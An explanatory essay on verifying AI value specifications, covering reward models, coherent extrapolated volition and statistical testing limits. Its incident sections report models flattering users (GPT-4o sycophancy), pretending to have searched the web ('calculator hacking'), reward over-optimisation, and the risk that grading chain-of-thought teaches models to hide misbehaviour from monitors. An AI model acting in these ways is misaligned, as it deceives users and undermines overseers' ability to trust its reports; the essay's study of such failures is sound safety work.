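# Verifying a value specification that is too large to inspect

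## What is a value specification, and what would verifying one mean?

A value specification is a complete account of what an AI system should treat as better or worse. It can be text, computer code, or a large set of numbers, called parameters, produced by machine learning. Several proposals for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on what people want, would produce a value specification and have a powerful system act on it. Verifying the specification means finding out whether it is right, preferably before any system acts on it.

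These accounts are large because they are meant to be complete. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued against giving an AI a short list of moral principles. He wrote that human psychology has hundreds of drives, and that if programmers transferred only ten of them, the AI would disregard the rest. It might, for example, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. An account that includes everything important will probably be too long for anyone to read through.

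### Three kinds of value object

The *value object* is the finished thing that scores or ranks outcomes, and the *extraction procedure* is the method that produces it from facts about people (their choices, their ratings, perhaps their brains). A sound procedure can still produce a bad value object if the evidence is bad.

The simplest value object is a formula in code. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner meant to clean up as much dirt as possible. Its score, the amount of dirt collected, can be written in one line. If the robot can also empty its container, it scores highest by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and collecting it again. The formula should have scored how clean the floor is.

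The most common value specification in use is a reward model, a neural network that developers train on human judgements to score another system's outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise what they want but cannot write it down. Reward models can have billions of parameters. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes reward models for judging maths tutors, built on language models of 0.5, 1.5 and 2 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

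The remaining kind of specification is the output of an extrapolation, a computation of what people would want under better conditions than their present ones. Nobody has yet produced such a specification. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the subject of Yudkowsky's essay.

Developers also publish written "constitutions" for their models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes this as an emerging practice. A constitution can't be used to score anything until a model interprets it, so anyone checking a constitution has to check the interpreting model too.

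### How developers train a reward model

Training starts from comparisons. A person sees a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The network, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, gives each answer a score, $r_A$ and $r_B$. A statistical model from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores into a prediction of the person's choice:

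$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A leads by one point, the probability is 73%, and if A leads by two, it is 88%.

The training program then adjusts the parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it computes a penalty, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, and it minimizes the average penalty. If the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the penalty is about 2.13, and the next adjustment raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the penalty in one line of code; most of the engineering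 work is in supplying the data.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction unchanged. Since people compare answers to the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt would not change how well the model fits. An inspector who sees that an answer scored 7 therefore learns nothing without the scores of other answers to that prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measure. It also notes that using the formula does not imply that human values are literally a single number. The formula is used because it makes the fitting tractable.

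Scores are convenient, but they can't represent every set of preferences. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of someone choosing pizza toppings who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. These preferences are not coherent, meaning they contradict each other, and no set of scores can reproduce them. If the three comparisons occur equally often, the best fit gives all three toppings the same score, and anyone reading the finished model would conclude that the person had no preference among them.

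### What CEV would compute

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. CEV applies the same idea to all of humanity and to far harder questions. A very capable AI would start from detailed models of people's minds, possibly complete readouts of their brains, and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had gone on growing up together. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the *dynamic*. He did not specify how it would work, and he warned that the name guarantees nothing, because a programmer could give it to a process that represents Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

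People's extrapolated wishes would then count to the extent that they agree. Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures for discounting doubtful wishes: *spread* (how unpredictable the wish is), *muddle* (how far it contradicts itself) and *distance* (how hard it would be to explain to the person's present self). A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one of 60%. The AI would need more agreement to bring about a specific outcome than to prevent one, and if humanity's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. If it succeeded, the result might be a set of background rules for the world, or new code that humanity would rather run than CEV. The builders would not have designed this result and might never have seen it, although Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve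 or reject it.

### How an error gets into the object

Every value object depends on a theory of what values are and how they show in the evidence. Programmers turn the theory into code, someone supplies the data, and the code produces the object. A mistake can enter at any of these steps, and later steps will usually carry it forward.

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant whether his plan for a café is sound. One answer warns him that the rent exceeds any likely revenue, and another praises the plan at length. A good reward model would score the warning higher.

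The developers' theory is that the better answer is the one the asker prefers. The man is fond of his plan, so he picks the answer that praises it. The code records his choice correctly and the training runs as intended, so that answer ends up with the higher score. This is a *theory error*. The example is realistic, since Casper and colleagues report that training a chatbot to say things users approve of can lead it to pander to their opinions.

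So the developers change the theory and ask an accountant to choose, and she picks the warning. But a programmer has made a *code error* by swapping two terms in the penalty. The code now subtracts the chosen score from the rejected one, so every adjustment pushes the warning's score down. A reversed sign has also occurred in a real training run.

The programmer corrects the line of code. But the accountant has handed the comparisons to someone who is paid for each one and picks the longer answer without reading either. The praise is longer, so that person picks it. The theory and code are now both sound, but *data corruption* has produced the same bad ranking as before.

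The final scores for these two answers don't show which of the three mistakes produced them, and a check that exposes one mistake may miss another. Developers commonly hold back some of the comparisons from training and test whether the reward model predicts them. A model trained with the swapped terms would get most of them wrong, and someone would notice unless the testing code contained the same swap. The model trained on the askers' own choices would do well, because the held-back comparisons come from the same askers. The model that rewards length would also do well, because the held-back comparisons have the same fault as the training data.

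Even when every link is sound, a further gap remains, because people compare a finite number of answers and the network also scores answers unlike any they saw. Those scores depend on whatever pattern the network happened to learn in training.

CEV depends on the same steps, with more room for mistakes at each. The brain readouts could be inaccurate, and the code could be wrong in the way the potted plant example shows. As for the theory, Arbital concedes that even terms such as "know more" or "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden, so someone has to make value judgements before the process of finding values can start.

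### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification*, checking that they built the system right, so that it matches its specification, from *validation*, checking that they built the right system, so that it does what people needed. Russell and colleagues made this distinction, using the term "validity" for validation, and Casper and colleagues still make it. In everyday speech, "verifying" a value specification covers both.

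Russell and colleagues show that a machine can be proved to meet its requirements and still be harmful. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". Even if the proof is correct, $\phi$ may be false in the real world, or $\psi$ may be the wrong thing to require. For example, a correct proof that the vacuum cleaner maximises the dirt it collects would be about a useless robot. A further proof could not establish that $\psi$ is the right requirement, because it would need a separate formal statement of "beneficial" to compare $\psi$ with, and nobody has one. Yudkowsky raised the same worry about CEV when he asked what happens if the dynamic works as designed but not as planned.

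The distinction is clear for the vacuum cleaner, where the stated aim and the code are separate and can be compared. It is less clear for a reward model. Developers train one because they can't state what they want, so the only exact specification is the training objective, which is to minimize the average penalty on a particular file of comparisons. Checking the network against that objective can expose the swapped terms but not the careless clicker, whose choices are in the file and therefore part of the specification. For learned values, then, much of what looks like a technical fault is a validation problem, and validation has no formal standard.

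### Too large in two senses

A value object can be too large to inspect because it has too many parts to read. Reading the parameters of a two-billion-parameter reward model at one per second would take 63 years without a break, and the numbers would have no evident meaning. A value object can also rank too many possible outcomes for anyone to check one by one. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{300}$ sequences of 100 words. Most of them are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to check, and a reward model scores them all.

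A value specification can be short enough to read and still have too many possible outcomes to check. The vacuum cleaner's formula is one line long and anyone can read it, but its fault shows only when someone thinks of a particular behaviour, dumping the dirt, that its author had not considered. Making a specification shorter or more legible therefore makes its parts easier to inspect, but may leave its outcomes as hard to check as before. CEV would have both too many parts to inspect and too many outcomes to check.

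If one can't check every outcome, one can still check some. That requires a *test oracle*, which is any source of correct answers to the tests. For a program that multiplies numbers, a second calculator will do. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that where no automatic oracle exists, a human has to decide whether the behaviour is correct. For values, human judgement is usually the only oracle available. This is awkward for a proposal like CEV, which is meant to go beyond what people can currently judge. If Fred disagrees with his extrapolated volition, either he or the computation may be wrong.

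The choice of which outcomes to check also matters a great deal, because a system that acts on a value object looks for the outcomes that score highest. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the system searches, and *regret* is how much true value is lost by acting on the value object instead of on the true values. Suppose a system can choose among 1,000 plans, and the value object scores 999 of them correctly, the best of which is worth 10. It scores the last plan at 12, but that plan is a disaster worth −50. On plans drawn at random, the value object is right 99.9% of the time. A system that looks at ten random plans and takes the highest-scoring one will choose the disaster about once in a hundred tries. A system that searches all 1,000 plans using the same value object will choose the disaster every time, with a regret of 60.

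Reward models have this weakness in practice. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and says that training against it is prone to over-optimisation, so developers add terms that limit the optimisation. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that, even for one person with fixed, well-defined preferences, a system that rigidly optimises a subtly mis-specified objective can produce unacceptable results.

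A high score on a sample of ordinary cases would therefore not be enough. Verification would have to show that the theory behind the specification picks out what people really value, and that the code and data implement the theory without altering it. It would also have to bound the regret for outcomes found by a determined search, at the optimisation pressure the system will actually apply. The evidence would have to be independent of the faults it is meant to catch, so held-back comparisons from a careless rater would not qualify, because they share the rater's errors. These requirements do not demand perfection. Yudkowsky thought that the programmers need not get the dynamic exactly right the first time, provided it works well enough to ask what should replace it. His safety rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do, but the rule does not specify how to establish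 that.

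## What have errors in learned values looked like?

Developers have published several accounts of reward systems that went wrong, some in products with hundreds of millions of users. In most of these cases, a person noticed something odd in the output that routine tests had not flagged.

### A reversed sign

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a cheerful style. OpenAI first trained a reward model on labellers' choices of the best of four continuations. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the language model generated continuations, the reward model scored them, and the training program adjusted the language model to make high-scoring text more likely.

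A model that optimises the sentiment score and nothing else ends up writing incoherent text. To prevent this, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here $x$ is the passage, $y$ is the continuation, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The probability of writing $y$ after $x$ is $\pi(y|x)$ for the model in training and $\rho(y|x)$ for the original GPT-2. If the model in training has become 100 times likelier than the original to write some sentence, the logarithm of $\pi/\rho$ is 4.6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the sentence loses 0.46 points. The average of this logarithm over the model's own output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from the original,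 so the term is called the KL penalty. Because the original GPT-2 wrote ordinary English, the penalty keeps the trained model's output close to ordinary English. The team relied on the penalty for coherence, while the labellers judged style.

Then someone reorganised the code and introduced a bug. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), it reversed the sign of the reward and also the sign of the KL penalty. OpenAI adds that a reversed reward would usually produce incoherent text. This is puzzling at first, because reversing $r$ alone leaves the penalty in place, and the text should stay fluent. The remark makes sense if the first reversal applied to the whole of $R$, penalty included, so that the training rewarded drift away from English. Reversing the penalty as well would then have turned it back into a penalty. Invented numbers for three kinds of text show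 the effect:

| Continuation | Score $r$ | Penalty | Intended: $r$ − penalty | One reversal: −($r$ − penalty) | Two reversals: −$r$ − penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 1 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| Offensive and fluent | −2 | 1 | −3 | 3 | **1** |
| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | −10 | **10** | −10 |

Training favours the text with the highest total in each column. With one reversal, that text is gibberish, and with two, it is fluent text of the kind that people rate lowest. OpenAI had told its labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model quickly learned to write only those.

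This was a code error, and accurate ratings made it worse, since each low rating trained the model more precisely to produce the worst text. The bug also affected the penalty, which suggests that it was in the code that combines the two terms and not in the reward model. If so, the reward model would have passed a test on held-back comparisons. Anyone who read a page of the output would have known that something was wrong, but the team was asleep and found out only when training had finished. The labellers apparently saw the output during the run but could only give it low ratings, since OpenAI remarks that they could have prevented the incident with something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line.

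### Raters who reward the wrong thing

The same project also produced an error that no bug caused. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and posts from Reddit, an internet forum, using 60,000 four-way comparisons for its main models. It told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but gave them no instruction to penalise copying. The trained model became what OpenAI calls a "smart copier". Only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were absent from the article, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people. The model copied selectively, taking the start of a news article 77.6% of the time but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with uninformative preamble.

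The team checked 30 news summaries from each model and found that 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 6 from GPT-2 without the training. The reward would have been roughly right if accuracy were the only goal, but the labellers also preferred the copies to the human-written summaries, which the team judged to be accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They even preferred a crude baseline that always copies the first three sentences. OpenAI's explanation is that the labellers wanted to work fast and could do so by picking whichever summary copied. The error was therefore partly in the data, because people took a shortcut, and partly in the theory, because the instructions left out something the team cared about.

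Checking the labels was difficult because the task had no agreed answers. On four-way comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers on 46% of the Reddit summaries. With so much honest disagreement, it is hard to tell whether a labeller is taking a systematic shortcut or has different taste. The team also collected labels while the model trained, with about 30 minutes between generating a sample and receiving its label. They often discovered a drop in data quality only after a run was complete. Asking the same labellers to grade the finished model would not have helped, because the model had learned to satisfy them. The team found the copying by reading the summaries and counting the copied sentences.

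A similar mistake reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour known as sycophancy. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

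It is easy to see how an added signal can reverse a ranking. Suppose the primary signal puts an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal puts the flattering one 3 points above the honest one. With weights of 80% and 20%, the honest answer leads by 1 point. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by half a point. Neither signal has changed, and a test of either one alone would give the same result as before. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.)

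Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, where a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, those who tried the new version seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because the new signal already rewarded users' approval. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written guidelines for its models explicitly discourage it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about tone and style, and none flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and decided to launch, which it later said was the wrong call.

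OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. Detection took two days in a service with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In the same post, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That makes it mainly a theory error, the same one as in the café example.

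### The goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, ChatGPT increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", an optional personality meant to be playful. Nobody intended the reward to give high scores to metaphors with creatures in them, and OpenAI does not explain why it did.

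OpenAI found the first evidence by luck. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI began counting its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming, and OpenAI investigated no further. Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. A second analysis found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

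To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. It then checked how each reward signal had scored them. About four months after the first count, OpenAI found that the Nerdy reward favoured outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

By then the habit had spread beyond the personality. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses in the Nerdy style, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's own outputs as examples for further training, so a tic that one stage rewards becomes an example to imitate in the next. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI found raccoons, trolls,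 ogres and pigeons to be tics of the same kind. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the training data. These corrections to the value object did not fix the models that had already learned from it. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a written instruction to leave such creatures out of its answers in Codex unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

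The goblins did no harm, and they were unusually easy to study because "goblin" is a rare word that a computer can count. If the same reward had favoured a slightly overconfident tone, researchers would have had no single word to count.

### Bugs that left the output looking normal

GPT-5.1 had another habit, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. In a passage that a forum user, Jayjader, reposted, OpenAI attributed this to a bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools during training, and said the habit accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release. Like the reversed sign, this was a code error, but a user would see an ordinary answer that seemed to be based on a search.

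Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that OpenAI could have found calculator hacking before the release. To show this, they took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and ran an automated audit over the results. They call the evidence limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. Even after calculator hacking was known, its rate was hard to measure. They forecast that GPT-5.4 would show it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the gap seems to come from differences between the test set-up and the live product. OpenAI now includes a test for calculator hacking in its published safety report on GPT-5.4.

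Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also fed the wrong text into their rewards by accident. Current models write out their reasoning, the "chain of thought", before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could teach it to leave those signs out, so OpenAI has a policy against scoring the reasoning directly. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that some training runs had done so anyway for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and every "Instant" model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. A new automated system found the mistake. OpenAI measured no clear loss in how informative the reasoning was, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

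At Anthropic, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that reading 100 random samples of what the reward received would probably have caught it. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 of them include none is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. But the reader would have to know what to look for, and the method works only for common faults. An earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 1 sample in 10,000, so 100 random samples would have missed it at least 99% of the time.

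### A fault that looked like a finding

Researchers make these mistakes too, even when they are studying errors in rewards. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models better at persuading people that wrong answers are right, without making the models more accurate. It tested models on questions about long stories and on programming problems, where a computer can check the answers. For a model before and after training, it compared how often the answers were correct, how often people judged them correct, and how often people accepted wrong ones. Other researchers cited this as evidence that the problem arises without anyone designing a reward to be exploited.

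Another group, which had planned to build on the work, re-ran its code for the story questions and got a similar result. They also found that each of their trained models gave the same answer, A or B, about 98% of the time. The cause appeared to be missing information. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the model could accept more than 4,000, and for most questions this removed the passage with the answer. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

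The group then gave the full stories to a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training to about 70%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. The missing text does not fully explain the difference, because when the group kept the newer model but removed the stories again, accuracy fell sharply but did not decline during training as it had with the old set-up. The group did not repeat the tests with human raters, and it ran only small checks on the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions had lost their endings.

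The original researchers stand by their claim. They reply that cutting texts short is common practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates a person with no time to check a long source. The second point has some force, since real raters do skip the reading. But the paper mentioned neither choice, so a reader would assume the result applied to typical training. The critics do not dispute that optimising for human approval can produce misleading models. Their evidence only casts doubt on this study's estimate of how large the effect is.

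Peer reviewers missed the faults, and the critics published more than a year after the paper appeared. One reason may be that the model sounded convincing but was no more accurate than guessing, which is what the study's hypothesis predicted. Researchers who weren't expecting that result would normally have looked for a bug.

### Loud and quiet errors

An error is *loud* if it changes something that somebody is already watching, and *quiet* if it doesn't. This is separate from how harmful the error is. The reversed sign produced the worst output of any case here. An engineer who was awake would have noticed it after reading one sentence of the output, but nothing in the automated process responded to it.

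Safeguards can make an error harder to detect. The KL penalty is meant to keep a model's text normal, and in the 2019 incident it kept the text fluent while the model learned the wrong thing. Without a working penalty, the same bug would have produced gibberish, which even a crude automatic check can detect.

Subtle errors can also be too small to show up in an average. Suppose a sound reward model correctly predicts 70% of 1,000 held-out comparisons, a figure that varies by about 1.4 percentage points through chance alone. A reversed sign would lower it to about 30%. But an unwarranted preference for goblins that makes the model get one more comparison in 500 wrong would lower it by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance variation.

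Training can then turn a small preference into a visible habit. For the penalised reward $R$, the optimal policy produces each text with a probability proportional to $\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a metaphor that adds 0.1 to the reward becomes about $e \approx 2.7$ times as common, if it was initially rare. In the Bradley–Terry model, the same 0.1 would raise its chance of winning an otherwise tied comparison only from 50% to 52.5%. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, but the calculation shows why a fault too small to notice in the reward model's test results can be obvious in the behaviour of the model trained on it.

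Errors can probably be harder to notice than these cases suggest, because somebody eventually found each one. Nobody knows how many others went unnoticed, which is one reason some researchers plant errors on purpose and count how many an inspection finds.

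## How much can test questions with known answers show?

The simplest check on a value object is to ask it questions with known answers and count the mistakes. Under favourable conditions, a few questions can prove that a system will act on the right values. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) worked out those conditions in *Value Alignment Verification*. They wanted a test that, like a driver's test, is short and the same for every candidate.

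### The best case

The candidate is a robot with a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each situation, or *state*. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot both know, such as the colour of the floor. The person knows their own weights but not the robot's. The robot is *rational*, meaning that it always takes an action that is best by its own reward function. It is aligned if every action it might take is also best by the person's reward function. Many different weights produce the same behaviour, as when all of them are doubled, so comparing the two sets of weights number by number would be the wrong test.

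Suppose the robot crosses a floor of white and grey cells. The person's weights are −1 for a white cell and −3 for a grey one. Every choice the robot faces is between stepping on one grey cell and making a detour over some whole number of extra white cells. Call the robot's unknown weights $w_W$ and $w_G$. The tester asks two questions:

- Would you rather cross one grey cell or four white ones? The person would choose grey, since −3 is better than −4. A robot that agrees has $w_G > 4w_W$.
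- Would you rather cross one grey cell or two white ones? The person would choose white, since −2 is better than −3. A robot that agrees has $2w_W > w_G$.

If the robot's weights are a point on a plane, each question draws a line through the origin, and the answer shows which side the point is on. Two correct answers confine it to a wedge:

$$4w_W < w_G < 2w_W$$

Both inequalities can hold only if $w_W$ is negative and the weight on a grey cell is between two and four times $w_W$. Any such robot will accept a detour of one or two cells and refuse one of four or more. A three-cell detour is exactly as bad for the person as the grey cell, so either choice is fine. The two questions are therefore enough to verify the robot for every choice on this floor, although the tester never learns its weights. For example, a robot with weights of −10 for white and −25 for grey correctly passes.

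The certificate holds only for this floor. On a floor where the choice was between crossing two grey cells and crossing five white ones, the person would cross the white cells (−5 against −6). A robot with weights of −1 for white and −2.2 for grey would answer both test questions correctly but cross the grey cells here (−4.4 against −5), so the tester would need a third question to rule it out.

The robot must also express a definite preference each time. This rules out a robot that gives every cell a weight of zero, since it rates all routes equally. With more features, each question cuts a higher-dimensional space in the same way. Random cuts shrink the remaining region exponentially, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision the tester needs.

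In randomly generated grid worlds, tests of this kind made no mistakes. Brown and colleagues then tried a simulated car, where the program that wrote the test had to infer the person's hidden weights from answers. With a simulated person, the best tests gave the same verdict as a set of more than 1,000 questions 100% of the time, and one of these tests needed only six questions.

A pilot study using the researchers' own real preferences reached 72% accuracy. They had tried to make about half of the candidates aligned, so guessing would have scored around 50%. They judged a candidate to be aligned if the drive it produced seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it does not examine situations that a reasonable driver seldom reaches.

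### Two questions for infinitely many worlds

The same researchers also prove that if the tester can build any test world, two queries are enough to certify a rational robot in every world with the same states and the same true reward function, even if the actions and their consequences differ. The reward need not be a weighted sum of known features.

The proof uses gambles. Rescale the person's reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, and take a state worth 0.6. In the first test world, the robot can stay in that state forever or accept a 55% chance of the best state and a 45% chance of the worst. An aligned robot stays. In the second world, the chance of the best state is 65%, and an aligned robot gambles. A robot that does both must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester sets up a gamble like this in every state except the best and the worst. If the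 robot answers correctly everywhere, its reward function is within 0.05 of the person's in every state.

If the difference is small in every state, the total loss is limited. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the robot multiplies rewards for each step of delay. To keep the loss below $\epsilon$, the margin around each state's value must be $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot can collect at most 100 in total, and a margin of 0.05 guarantees that it loses at most 10.

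A "query" in this theorem is a request for the robot's complete policy, which is its action in every state. If the states were the 100-word texts in the first section, two queries would require two answers for each of $10^{300}$ texts. The tester must also know the true value of every state beforehand, and someone who knew that would have little need for a learned value object.

If the tester can only watch what the robot does and can't assume that it rationally follows a reward function, then no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment. Brown and colleagues prove this with a robot that acts at random, which has some chance of choosing correctly every time, however long the test is. A robot with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erring on each action will pass a 1,000-question test 37% of the time.

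Reward models satisfy one of the assumptions surprisingly well, because the last layer of a typical reward model computes a weighted sum of features, often thousands of them, which the rest of the network has extracted from the text. An inspector can read those weights from the file, but nobody knows what the right weights would be or whether the features include everything people care about. Brown and colleagues reply that some robots can detect when their features don't explain a person's input and can ask for new features. A test based on approximate features would no longer be a proof, but they say it may still be useful.

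### What a clean record shows

Without these assumptions, a tester has to rely on statistics. If a value object gets a random question wrong with probability $p$, it answers $n$ independent questions without a mistake with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a tester asks $n$ questions and finds no mistakes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 3,000 questions without a mistake, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the rate were higher, the tester would see no mistakes less than one time in 20. One mistake in $n$ questions raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

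At a failure rate of 0.1%, a service with 500 million weekly users would have 500,000 failures a week even if each user sent only one message. The bound also assumes that the tester drew the questions at random from those the object will face in use, and that the answer key is correct. If 1% of the key is wrong, a flawless value object will appear to fail about 30 of 3,000 questions, and someone will have to re-examine each one. OpenAI's researchers and labellers disagreed often enough in 2019 that a 1% error rate would be low for an answer key.

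The same arithmetic applies to aircraft and nuclear plants, which have stricter reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

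Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli at NASA fitted a trend to these figures and calculated that reaching the target would take 23 fixes. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, even if the trend held that far.

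They did find an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing can reach the same target in 16 days, because inputs can be run far faster than the system will receive them in use. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone must also check the answers. For value objects, the reverse tends to be true, since an optimiser can query a reward model as fast as the hardware allows, while the tester waits for people to supply correct answers.

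Others in the field agree on the general limit but not on how much it matters. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can meaningfully quantify reliability in at least some cases and miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try, though he doubts that it will be practical in every case.

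### Rare errors under search

Aircraft software has to handle whatever inputs arise in flight. A value object under optimisation pressure has to handle harder inputs, because a search for high scores leads to the outcomes that it scores too highly.

Suppose that one output in 10,000 is bad but gets a higher score than any sound output. A simple way to use a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes $n$ outputs and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The program keeps a bad output whenever at least one is among the $n$, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9999^n$:

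| Outputs compared | Chance of choosing a bad one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The same value object would get through a test on 3,000 random outputs without an error 74% of the time. A developer could then correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and still deploy a system that chooses a bad output more than half the time.

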